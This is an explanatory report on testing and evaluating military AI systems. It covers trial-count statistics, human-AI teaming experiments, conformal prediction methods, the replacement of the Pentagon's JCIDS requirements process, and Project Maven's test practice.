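Testers can estimate how many failure-free trials they need by dividing three by the highest acceptable failure rate. Cutting that rate to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many trials. To show a 99 per cent success rate, testers need 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if they plan to allow one.

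A good system can easily fail such a test. A sensor that detects 99.5 per cent of launches has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. The programme office must either buy a sensor much better than its requirement or pay for a longer test that allows some misses.

The 95 per cent in this calculation means that the test would pass a sensor below the 99 per cent standard no more than 5 per cent of the time. Whether a pilot's confidence is justified also depends on the assumptions that the system stays fixed, that the trials represent its use, and that the trials are independent of one another.

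The first assumption is harder to meet with AI because engineers retrain models. If the contractor releases a new version every month, testers must either repeat the 299 trials each time or justify applying the old results to the new weights. A sensor that learns in use may change even during the test.

Trials are representative if their mix of conditions matches what the system will meet, which may include conditions the testers haven't thought of. Even representative trials can hide a serious fault. Suppose a sensor misses every launch over snow and detects all others. If only one launch in 200 is over snow, its overall success rate is 99.5 per cent, but it would miss every launch for a squadron that moved to a snow-covered part of the Arctic.

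Trials are not independent when they share a cause of success or failure. Testers might collect 300 launches during ten flights, with the same weather, background and camera throughout each flight. If all the launches in a flight always have the same result, the testers effectively have ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials show only that the success rate is at least about 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Making 30 altered copies of each recording would cause the same problem, and a simulator can produce thousands of trials that all share one modelling error.

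The zero-failure calculation is therefore best treated as a minimum for one claim in one set of conditions. An assurance case can combine it with other evidence, such as component tests or an analysis of the sensor's physical limits. The authority must still decide how bad a failure would be, because 59 trials may be plenty for a tool that suggests photographs for an analyst to check, while 2,995 may be too few for a sensor that protects aircrew.

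### Test history and calibrated trust

The Army workshop's discussion of confidence was less formal. Jennie Hwang, one of the workshop's chairs, said that justified confidence in AI requires six components to work together: software, hardware, data, computing, communication and human integration. She also stressed the need to assess uncertainty. Her list can help testers check whether an assurance case covers enough of the system. The sensor's model may be excellent, but a slow processor could delay the alarm until it is useless. The National Academies record does not include a method for measuring the six components or combining the results.

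Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, explained why AI is expensive to test. Efficient test designs rely on knowing how similar systems behaved in the past. Radar testers can draw on about 80 years of gradual changes, performance tests and operator experience, but AI has very little comparable history.

Frase proposed that the military build that history faster by storing test results and records from fielded systems where other programmes can find them, including in versions for different levels of classification. This would help testers choose test conditions, though it may work less well than it did for radar. Engineers can usually predict which earlier results still apply after they change a radar's antenna, but often can't after they retrain a neural network.

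She also suggested sorting AI products into tiers, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. The agency bases its scrutiny on a device's risk and complexity, gives priority to breakthrough devices, and continues to monitor products after approval. A tiered system would let the Army focus most of its testing where failure would do the most harm. The Army would have to classify uses as well as products, because the same image-recognition model could help a clerk count trucks or a weapon choose a target.

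Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, described what he called well-calibrated trust. In his account, designers and testers know what a system can do and where it fails, and they modify it so that unavoidable failures do not endanger the user. Operators learn its limits through training and a clear interface, take responsibility for it and use it in suitable settings. Commanders and policymakers understand the risks of what they authorise. These roles resemble the Air Force committee's three levels, but Scharre puts more emphasis on what each group must do to justify its confidence in the system.

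According to the National Academies record, Scharre thought that the Pentagon already had effective procedures for building this kind of trust in complex systems and should adapt them for machine learning. He also wanted it to have the processes and authority to retrain algorithms continuously on data from the field. These aims are in some tension, because retraining can change a model's limits, and operators would then have to learn them again. With frequent updates, crews' trust could be well calibrated to an earlier version of the model but not to the one on their aircraft.

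### The operator as part of what is tested

Tate's third condition means that testers have to judge an AI-enabled system together with the people who use it. Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented experimental evidence on this point at the workshop. She said that software usually gathers information and recommends an action, which a human then approves or rejects, often with too little information to decide well. Her team tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the information behind the recommendation.

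Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh wanted to improve situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term to mean perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022) reported their first experiment, with 90 people recruited online. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) added a second group of 90.

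Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. They examined six charts of the proposed landing path, chose to proceed or abort, saw the computer's recommendation and then made a final decision. Beforehand, the researchers showed some participants nothing about conditions at Mars, showed others the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, and had the rest also answer questions about them. Half of all participants also had to grade each chart. This made six groups of about 15 people, and each person completed ten landings.

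The "AI" was scripted to be right every time in the first phase and 60 per cent of the time in the second, where it failed in particular weather. The papers do not give standardised effect sizes, but their F-statistics can be converted to partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Psychologists usually call a value above 0.14 large.

| Effect of showing conditions at Mars | Result | Partial eta squared |
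|---|---|---|
| AI always right: agreement before seeing its advice | Rose from about 60–85% to 80–95% (p = 0.0001) | 0.20 |
| AI always right: changing one's decision to match its advice | Less common (p < 0.0001) | 0.32 |
| AI always right: final agreement | About 90% in every condition (p = 0.93) | Near zero |
| AI right 60% of the time: final agreement when it was wrong | Fell towards 40% (p = 0.0006) | 0.17 |

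The last result matters most for testing because background information helped people reject bad advice. But even the best-informed participants accepted wrong recommendations about 40 per cent of the time. Grading the charts, which is closer to the usual method of asking a human to check the machine's suggestion, did not significantly affect these decisions. People who saw the extra information also reported more effort and mental demand.

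Feigh's account at the workshop was somewhat stronger than the published results. According to the National Academies record, greater awareness significantly predicted final agreement and made people less trusting of the AI. In the papers, Srivastava and colleagues found no significant change in final agreement in either phase across all landings combined, and the fall in trust was not significant either (p = 0.48). The 2022 paper, which the workshop record cites, could not show whether people spotted the AI's errors, because the AI made none in that phase.

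The experiment's conditions also differed from those in an Army command post. The participants had no experience of the task and no time limit, and they could see the weather that caused the AI's errors. A battalion commander may have only minutes to decide and may lack the report that would reveal the mistake. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) compared this kind of background information with explanations of the AI's advice. Final agreement was the same with both, but people who saw the background information were less likely to rely on the AI when they should not have, and were better at identifying the conditions in which it erred.

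The workshop's planners disagreed about how much uncertainty to show a commander. Conrad Tucker asked whether a single best estimate or a distribution (a range of possible values with their probabilities) was more relevant to command and control. Aaron Luttman said distributions are not often used in practice, but that one could help an operator explain why they chose a course of action. Catherine Crawford thought some decision-makers might find the variability unhelpful or even unsettling.

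Both may be right, since Luttman described how people justify a decision and Crawford described how they make one. A system could show the commander a simple estimate and keep the full distribution for staff officers or a later review. Nobody at the workshop presented evidence on which display leads to better decisions, but testers could compare them by giving commanders the same scenarios with different displays.

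The National Academies committee found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for writing and assessing measures of how well people and systems work together (Finding 2-1). It asks the department's leaders to prioritize such measures from design through maintenance in service (Recommendation 2-1). The committee distinguishes measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. For a sensor that warns pilots of an attack, the time a pilot takes to respond to an alarm would measure performance, and the share of attacked aircraft that escape would measure effectiveness.

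The committee also wants these measures to include assessments of user trust and justified confidence. Trust questionnaires can miss improvements in how people use an AI's advice. In the Mars experiment, background information helped people respond better when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted it. Recording how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice is more informative.

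Later work suggests that this remains difficult. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) summarised a session at an international meeting on military AI in Seoul. They warned that many systems depend on a human to correct the machine's errors, but that testers do not usually check whether the human does so and tend to overlook cases in which the human overrules a machine that was right. When people at the session were asked whether human-centred testing includes measuring human performance, more rejected the idea than accepted it. Only a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, but the result suggests that the term "human-centred testing" itself lacks an agreed meaning.

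Helmer and colleagues point out that a model with 95 per cent reliability may perform worse in practice than one with 90 per cent if people find its errors harder to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that users of the 95 per cent model correct a fifth of its errors and wrongly overrule 2 per cent of its correct answers. The team is then right 94.1 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2). If users of the 90 per cent model correct 70 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrule 1 per cent of its correct answers, that team is right 96.1 per cent of the time, so a buyer who compared only the models' reliability would choose the worse system.

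Testers would need about 1,800 independent trials of each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. According to Helmer and colleagues, most programmes can get tens of participants at best. Each person can do several trials, but those trials are not fully independent because people repeat their habits. There is also no validated way yet to simulate the users.

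Testers can make better use of a small number of participants by splitting the evaluation in two. They can first run the model on thousands of recordings, without any people present, to find out how often it is right. They can then use the participants to measure how people respond to correct and incorrect outputs, and include many more errors than the model would normally make. However, people adjust to the errors they see. Someone who has watched an AI fail in four landings out of ten will probably check it more carefully than a pilot whose sensor has been right for months.

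## Measuring uncertainty in individual predictions

A success rate from testing describes a model's results over many cases, but an analyst looking at one blurred image needs to know how much to trust the model on that image. At the Army workshop, Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, presented a method that gives the user a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set is a list of possible labels that should include the right one in, say, 95 per cent of cases. Roth's example in the National Academies record is a group of grainy photographs that might show squirrels, weasels or muskrats, but clearly do not show trucks. A larger set means the model is more uncertain, and the labels in it show which answers remain plausible.

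### Split conformal prediction

Roth builds these sets with conformal prediction, which engineers can add to any trained model, even one whose workings they cannot inspect. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, step by step. Suppose a model sorts vehicles in drone images into five types, and engineers will accept an error rate, α, of 5 per cent.

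1. The engineers start with the trained model. For each image, it gives every label a number between 0 and 1, and the five numbers add up to 1. They look like probabilities but may be badly wrong.
2. They choose a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a label fits the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's number for that label.
3. They take *n* labelled images that the model never saw in training, known as the holdout or calibration set, and calculate the score of each image's true label.
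4. They sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position *k*, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

5. For a new image, they calculate the score of every possible label and keep the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, *k* is 1,000 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.88. If the model gives "tank" 0.94 on a clear image, no other label can have more than 0.06, and the set contains only "tank". A vehicle half hidden by trees might produce these results:

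| Label | Model's number | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Self-propelled gun | 0.35 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 0.13 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| Bus | 0.01 | 0.99 | No |

The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new image is ranked with the 999 old ones. If nothing distinguishes it from them, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The score is no higher than the threshold in 950 of those places, so the set contains the true label with 95 per cent probability, or slightly more if some scores tie.

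### What the guarantee covers

The argument requires the old and new images to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probability of the data. Independent images from the same source under the same conditions meet this requirement. The set then contains the true label at least 95 per cent of the time, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and all the new images they might receive. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its sets may be too large to be useful.

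Engineers normally have only one calibration set, so coverage (the share of new images whose prediction sets contain the true label) may be a little above or below the target. With 999 calibration images and a 95 per cent target, coverage will usually fall between about 93.6 and 96.3 per cent, based on the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates.

The guarantee does not apply to a particular image, or to the group of images whose set contains only one label. This matters for the missile-warning sensor, which has only two labels. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that a two-label system can reach 90 per cent coverage even if every single-label answer is wrong, by returning both labels 90 per cent of the time and one wrong label the other 10 per cent.

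Average coverage can also be high when the prediction sets fail completely for a small group, just as the sensor's overall success rate was high despite its failure over snow. If 4 per cent of the vehicle images show snow and their sets never contain the true label, while the sets for the other 96 per cent contain it 99 per cent of the time, average coverage is still about 95 per cent (0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0). Roth gave the same warning about any group that makes up less than 5 per cent of a population.

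Milder versions of this occur in real data. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested a model on photographs of seven skin conditions, coverage was on target overall but too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other condition, including melanoma. A military model could fail in the same way on a rare but dangerous vehicle.

### Coverage within overlapping groups

One remedy is to calibrate separately for snow, night and partly hidden vehicles, but Roth pointed out that groups often overlap, and one image may belong to all three. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. At α = 0.05, the formula needs at least 19 calibration images before it can exclude any label, so engineers would need more than 19,000 images to reach that minimum in every combination. They could instead use the highest threshold from any group an image belongs to, but this tends to make the prediction sets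 larger than necessary.

Multivalid prediction sets are designed to reach the target coverage within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this with a single calibration set. It is one of three papers by Roth and his co-authors that the workshop record cites. The simpler algorithm in the paper starts with a basic threshold and adds a correction for each group that an image belongs to. If the basic threshold were 0.80, with corrections of 0.10 for snow and 0.05 for night, a snowy night image would get a threshold of 0.95. The algorithm chooses the corrections by penalising thresholds that are too low 19 times as heavily as thresholds that are too high by the same amount, the ratio that produces 95 per cent coverage.

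A second algorithm also requires correct coverage at each threshold it uses. Without this condition, a system could reach 95 per cent coverage by listing every label for 95 per cent of images and no labels for the rest.

Engineers must list the groups before calibration. If they leave out dust, the method does not guarantee correct coverage in dusty conditions. Correct coverage for snow and for night also does not guarantee correct coverage for snowy nights unless the engineers list that combination too. No method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, so testers still have to decide which conditions matter.

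### When conditions change

Jung and colleagues also assume exchangeable data, so their method does not solve domain shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training or test data. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that this shift can be serious, although they use civilian data.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in small images cut from tissue slides from three hospitals, and coverage fell below target on images from two others. Coverage also failed when they kept the original hospitals but changed the proportion of images with tumours. A model that identifies vehicles could therefore lose coverage because an enemy brought up more self-propelled guns, even if each gun looked exactly like those in the calibration set. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored coverage, but the researchers note that each new setting would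 need its own labelled images.

Engineers who have new images but no labels can give more weight to the calibration images most similar to the new ones. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports a test on wildlife cameras in new locations, with a coverage target of 80 per cent. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell well short of the target on average, while the weighted methods stayed close to it.

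A method's average error rate can be near the target even when many individual calibrations exceed it. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) estimated household wealth from satellite images of nine countries left out of training. The goal was for no more than 5 per cent of calibrations to exceed the permitted error rate. Two methods that ignored the shift between the old and new images exceeded it in 26 and 29 per cent of trials, and a weighted method that controlled only the average did so in 19 per cent. The paper's own method cut this to 1.6 per cent, with intervals about 12 to 14 per cent wider. However, the results include only trials in which the old and new images overlapped enough. Weighting cannot help with a kind of terrain that is missing from the calibration set.

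Another approach suits a force that knows which environments it may face but not which comes next. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, start by calibrating separately on each environment and combining the sets. If the desert calibration gives "tank" and the snow calibration gives "tank or truck", the user sees "tank or truck". This guarantees coverage in either environment or any mixture of them, but the sets are larger, and much of the paper is about keeping them small. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use a second model to estimate which environment an image comes from and adjust the threshold to match. Their guarantee depends on the second model's accuracy and also covers only mixtures of known environments.

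Prediction sets with good coverage may still be too large to help an analyst much. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a model classified satellite images from five world regions into 62 categories. Overall coverage was 88.6 per cent against a target of 90 per cent, with lower coverage in Asia and Europe. The median prediction set contained about seven labels.

Some shifts do little harm. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage changed by less than one percentage point when researchers tested models on online comments about different demographic groups and on product reviews from different users and periods. Testers therefore need to measure the effect of each expected change by group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a test in which 10 per cent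 of the images came from outside the original domain. Standard conformal prediction still reached 90 per cent coverage overall, but fell short on the images for which the model was least reliable.

### Learning from feedback

The algorithm that Roth presented at the workshop deals with change by adjusting its thresholds after each prediction, which statisticians call online learning. He and his co-authors had shown in *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) that such a method was possible, but their procedure for prediction intervals took far too much computing for practical use. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a fast version. It keeps a running count of hits and misses for every group and range of thresholds. If the sets for night images miss the true label too often, later night images tend to get a higher threshold and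 therefore larger sets.

Coverage in each group will approach the target over time even if the data are not exchangeable, and even if an opponent chooses each new image after seeing all the earlier predictions. But this guarantee covers only long-run averages, so an opponent could still cause a miss at a critical moment, or make the images so confusing that the prediction sets become too large to be useful. The guarantee also differs from certified robustness, which limits how much a small alteration to an input can change a model's output.

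Bastani and colleagues tested the algorithm on several kinds of data with a target of 90 per cent. With 20 overlapping groups in simulated data, it came close to the target in every group after 20,000 examples. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For 20 groups and the 40 threshold ranges they used, guaranteeing an error below five percentage points would take billions of examples in each combination of group and range. They think this is a limitation of their proof, not of the algorithm.

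When Aaron Luttman asked whether the tighter prediction intervals made a difference in practice, Roth insisted that they were not merely of academic interest. He said closer attention to subgroups had led to different decisions in real cases, but the National Academies record does not describe any. The published experiments support part of his answer. On census data from California, the algorithm gave narrower income ranges than two standard methods and had the right coverage in each racial and gender group. On ordinary photographs, where the researchers measured only overall coverage, its prediction sets averaged 2.14 labels, slightly more than the 2.05 of an existing method.

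None of these experiments measured decisions. A smaller set helps an analyst only if the removed label would have changed what the analyst did. Cutting "tank or self-propelled gun" to "tank" may make no difference to a commander who would attack either, but cutting "tank or bus" to "tank" could prevent a disaster, or cause one if the set is wrong.

### Whether a combat unit could supply the labels

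The online algorithm needs to learn the true label after each prediction. The workshop record mentions that the algorithm can tolerate unexpected changes but not that it needs this feedback. This need is the main obstacle to using it in combat. Labels may arrive late or not at all over the poor connections mentioned in the National Academies project description, and a vehicle photographed by a drone may drive away before anyone can identify it. Units are also more likely to check the vehicles they attack than the ones they ignore, so the labels they collect would misrepresent the model's errors.

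Feedback is easier to get on a training range, where testers know which vehicles are present, or for tasks such as predicting fuel use, where the true value is soon known. Most units could probably supply only occasional, late labels for identifying enemy vehicles. The batch version of multivalid prediction needs no labels after calibration, but it works only if conditions stay the same.

Researchers have started to relax the requirement. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, allow some labels to be missing. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) deals with late labels and focuses on whether they are still informative when they arrive. For example, a label from last week's desert patrol may be of little use for today's images from a town.

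In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that nobody ever checks the system's predictions. Instead, the algorithm picks a small share of images at random, makes no prediction for them and asks for the true label, perhaps from a human expert. It would query about 100 of the first 1,000 images, or 10,000 of the first million. This is more realistic for the Army if the expert can identify the vehicle. The guarantee holds however the data change, but only if the sequence was fixed in advance, so it does not cover an enemy who changes camouflage in response to the system's behaviour.

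The guarantee is also weak for short operations. If engineers aim for 95 per cent coverage and let the algorithm choose among 20 thresholds, the bound proved by Skalse and colleagues is only about 50 per cent over 1,000 images, rising to about 90.5 per cent over a million. These figures count each query as a miss, and actual coverage can be higher. An intelligence centre that handles images from many units might process enough for the guarantee to be useful, but a single battalion probably would not.

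## From requirements to whole-system tests

Conformal prediction lets engineers choose how often a system may be wrong, but someone still has to decide whether one error in 20 is acceptable. In chapter 4 of the Air Force report, the National Academies committee calls this kind of decision a "fundamental and persistent challenge" for AI. Testers need to know which requirements apply to a model on its own and which apply once it is part of a larger system.

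### Requirements for a model and for a system

The missile-warning sensor shows why the two sets of requirements differ. Its buyer sets limits for the whole sensor, such as one false alarm in ten flying hours, but the model labels single infrared frames. If the camera takes 100 frames a second, or 360,000 an hour, a model that mislabels only one empty frame in 10,000 would produce about 36 false detections an hour, 360 times the limit.

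Engineers could make the sensor wait for five positive frames in a row before it sounds the alarm. This would remove most isolated errors, but not those caused by a reflection that stays in view for a full second. Testers therefore can't derive the model's acceptable error rate from the buyer's requirements alone. It also depends on how the rest of the sensor uses the model's outputs and how long the errors last.

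Speakers told the National Academies committee that requirements should reflect what operators need, but admitted that it is hard to write complete requirements for software whose behaviour is statistical and may change with every update. The committee considers this harder for the integrated system. It expects fixed key performance parameters to remain useful in some areas, such as the safety and security of safety-critical systems, but wants more flexibility elsewhere.

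Requirements can be too narrow or too broad. The committee warns that officials could reject an AI system that did better than expected in testing because it missed one narrowly defined requirement. For example, a new sensor might detect 99 per cent of launches but fail because the contract requires a brightness reading that only the old hand-written rules used. A requirement to "detect missiles reliably" is too broad because it doesn't specify what testers should measure.

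### Recommendations 4-2 and 4-3

In Recommendation 4-2, the National Academies committee asks the Department of the Air Force to link proposed AI, whenever possible, to existing requirements from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) instead of starting that process again. JCIDS was a process for approving requirements across the armed forces, and most large weapons programmes took their requirements from it when the committee wrote its report. The committee also asks the department to use development methods in which programmers, security specialists and operators work together on small, frequent releases. It expected this to shorten development and fielding considerably.

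The gain was probably smaller for pure software, because programmes on the software acquisition pathway were already exempt from JCIDS, as the committee points out in a footnote. The recommendation mattered more for AI going into aircraft and other hardware.

The committee concedes that looser requirements risk making performance specifications too broad, and that the wording of a contract may differ from what users need. It argues that continuous discussion among developers, users, acquisition officials and testers can reduce these risks substantially. Discussion should help people notice a mismatch early, but it won't settle a dispute if the contractor believes its model is good enough and the squadron disagrees. One solution is to fix a few limits in the contract, such as the sensor's detection and false-alarm rates, and leave the frame-level scores open while the design develops.

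In Recommendation 4-3, the committee asks the DAF to include AI requirements in programmes of record (established programmes with their own funding) and to put AI testing into the master plan for the host weapon. At the time, the department usually "bolted on" AI after a system was in service. Planning for the model from the start would let engineers fit the recording equipment and computing power it needs.

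The disadvantage is that the AI then depends on the weapon's schedule. One speaker described a delay in flight testing that held up an AI capability intended for rapid testing. Another described a programme owner who set overly restrictive conditions for updating the AI. The committee warns testers not to let AI testing be "held hostage" in this way, and suggests doing much of it before integration. The sensor's contractor could test the model on recorded launches while the aircraft was still being built, and save the flights for testing timing, vibration and alarms. This only works if engineers have already translated the system's requirements into requirements for the model, which is the problem the committee started with.

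### The end of JCIDS

The Pentagon has since abolished JCIDS, the process named in Recommendation 4-2. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered its closure in a memo of 20 August 2025, returning the setting of requirements to the services after 22 years. A signed memo with the same title as the August one, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November. It orders the Joint Staff to begin closing JCIDS immediately and rescind its instructions and manuals within 120 days. It also orders the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers, to stop approving the services' own requirements as far as the law allows.

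A replacement took effect on 15 January 2026, according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process*, a set of slides on the Military Health System Research Symposium website. Each service now approves its own requirements in its own format. The council ranks the main operational problems facing the forces as a whole and reviews service documents for duplication and for how well systems work together.

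The DAF can therefore no longer follow Recommendation 4-2 literally for new needs, although the old JCIDS documents still record what units asked for. It could follow the intent by linking AI proposals to its own approved requirements or to one of the ranked problems. But an operational problem needs more detail than a requirement before it can be tested. "Find mobile missile launchers faster", for example, becomes testable only when someone adds a detection rate, a time limit and the conditions in which both apply. According to the MHSRS slides, the new process also allows the combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, to specify a task, conditions and standards themselves, without a service as sponsor. These specifications may be more useful to testers than the ranked problems.

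The reform also makes the risks of looser requirements more urgent. The Office of the Secretary of War wants the services to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for faster delivery or lower cost. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) welcomed the extra speed but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The reform affects Recommendation 4-3 less, because the memo does not abolish programmes of record or their test plans. The performance figures in those plans will now usually come from the service buying the system.

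### Project Maven

The National Academies committee's main example of flexible requirements is Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in April 2017. The committee calls it the Pentagon's first programme to put machine learning into operation at speed and scale. Its first task was to help analysts process video from small and medium-altitude drones. In the project's first year, the team adapted commercial software that detects, classifies and tracks objects. The project later took on other work, including machine translation, facial recognition and the analysis of captured documents.

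The Maven team searched the JCIDS databases exhaustively for requirements in which units had asked for help with drone video. When it could match a commercial algorithm to one of these requirements, it turned the requirement into a request for proposals. The old requirements established a need, which gave the team a basis for buying the software. But no formal requirement specified how well a model had to perform, so reusing the old ones did not give the team a standard to test against.

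The team had to set its own measures. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks, and the model marks 90 objects as trucks, 72 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of real trucks that it finds, is 72 per cent. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 80 per cent. Its F-score, which combines the two, is about 76 per cent.

These figures also depend on what counts as a correct mark. Testers judge this by intersection over union, which is the area where the model's box overlaps the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and the model's box is two pixels to the left of the true one, the result is 80 divided by 120, or 0.67. The mark counts as correct if the testers require 0.5, but not if they require 0.75. A contract that requires 80 per cent precision is therefore ambiguous unless it also states the minimum overlap.

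Maven's original staff had no experience of testing AI and relied heavily on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, military research laboratories and companies. The process that they developed had five main steps:

1. The vendor tested its algorithm and reported the results.
2. Maven checked the quality of the data and ran its own tests, using withheld data that the vendor had never seen.
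3. The team tested the model in the Maven Integration Lab.
4. It tested the model during live flights.
5. It explained the results to operational users in terms relevant to their work, and the two sides agreed whether the model performed adequately under operational conditions, compared with the existing non-AI system.

In 2019 and 2020, an updated vision model scored worse on the withheld data than the version already in use. All earlier updates had improved the scores, so the team suspected a fault in its own tests and repeated them with more data, but got the same result. Users needed the update urgently, but Maven delayed it until somebody could explain the drop. The team eventually discovered that the vendor had lost several key data scientists, and that their replacements knew the model less well and had not tested the update enough. Maven fielded the model after it had been improved,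 retrained and retested.

The National Academies committee illustrates retraining for new conditions with a different programme, the Global Synthetic Weather Radar. It uses lightning data, satellite images and numerical weather models to estimate what a radar would show in places without one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory based it on earlier work for US civil aviation and had to modify and retrain it for other parts of the world. NextGen Federal Systems, the company that took it over, then checked its own version against the laboratory's prototype. This is a good way to find copying errors, but an exact copy would repeat any errors in the prototype, such as wrong estimates of storms over the Sahara.

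### What Maven can and cannot show

Maven is good evidence that a government team can find faults a vendor has missed, even when the team starts with little expertise. It also shows the value of comparing a new tool with the existing way of working. Suppose analysts find 70 of 100 vehicles without help. A model that finds only 60 might fail a numerical requirement, but if ten of those 60 are vehicles the analysts missed, the two together could find 80.

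However, the case study contains no figures for the models' accuracy or for the analysts' performance without them, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The only performance figure is about speed. According to the National Academies committee's chapter on testing, one developer's test system cut the time needed to evaluate vendors' models "from months to hours". Acceptance by agreement also risks letting users who urgently need a tool accept a worse one. In the 2019–20 incident, the testers had to hold back an update the users wanted.

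The study's committee included John Shanahan, who, as first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up a test directorate based on Maven's lessons. Jane Pinelis, who led Maven's test team, briefed the committee. As insiders, they were well placed to know what had happened, but an independent review might have included more failures.

More importantly, the video models gave their results to analysts, who could look again at a doubtful detection. A pilot with seconds to avoid a missile cannot do that, and no one can do it for a drone that acts without waiting for a human. Maven's methods would be a sensible start for testing such systems, but its record is not evidence that they would be enough.

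### Why good model scores are not enough

The National Academies committee found that the DAF's AI work had concentrated on computer vision and language processing and had not yet extended to full system-level testing (Finding 3-5). The test tools that companies showed the committee measured a model's accuracy in isolation, and most were designed for vision.

An accurate model can still be part of an unsafe system, as with the slow processor that delays the alarm. The aircraft's vibration might also blur the images in a way that did not appear in any laboratory recording. A single score can also hide a dangerous change in the model itself. Mean average precision, one of Maven's measures, averages a model's results over all object types. Suppose an update raises the score for each of four common vehicle types from 0.80 to 0.84 but lowers it for missile launchers from 0.60 to 0.50. The overall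 score rises from 0.760 to 0.772, although the model has become worse at finding the most dangerous target.

Part of the difficulty is organisational. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) points out that different organisations carry out contractor, developmental and operational tests, with different aims and degrees of realism. For the sensor, the three tests might use stored recordings, an instrumented range and an ordinary squadron. If each organisation uses its own conditions and measures, it is hard to tell why the detection rate fell from 99 per cent in the first test to 93 per cent in the last.

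Access to data can be another barrier. The Pentagon may have no right to see a company's training data, and may hold mission data that it cannot share with the company. Seif and colleagues, one of whom worked at DOT&E, propose combining evidence from tests with different levels of realism, and illustrate this with the detection of enemy targets. They base their argument on a literature review and that worked example, so the method still needs a trial on a real programme.

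### Test methods from autonomous vehicles

The National Academies committee looked at self-driving cars as an example of how a company tests AI within a safety-critical system. A member of NVIDIA's vehicle safety team described a cycle that starts with a specification of what the car must do. Engineers use the specification to build a model of the risks, derive functional requirements from those risks, and revise all three as they learn more. According to the committee, NVIDIA assumes that AI will always have some way to fail and that no known formal method can prove it correct. That assumption is compatible with the Pentagon's advice to use formal methods, because a bound on a model's errors does not prove its answers right.

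NVIDIA breaks requirements into the smallest parts that testers can check. For a car that must avoid pedestrians, the parts might be detecting a person, estimating their path, deciding to brake and braking in time. This makes failures easier to trace, but separate tests can miss problems that arise when the parts interact. A detector that misses a pedestrian for half a second may pass its own test and still cause errors in the software that estimates the pedestrian's path.

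The company also checks whether its data are sound and complete. Since engineers can't list every input that could affect safety, they define the conditions in which the car may operate and study failures on the road that testing missed. For the sensor, they might similarly allow desert flights by day and exclude snow until they have data for it.

NVIDIA described four test methods, which could be adapted for the sensor as follows.

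| Method | Use with the missile-warning sensor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of collected data | Play recordings from earlier flights to the sensor | The recorded scene cannot respond to the alarm |
| Replay of augmented data | Add a computer-generated missile to a real recording of snow | The missile may not look like a real one |
| Simulation | Generate the whole scene and let the aircraft turn after the alarm | Errors in the simulator affect every result |
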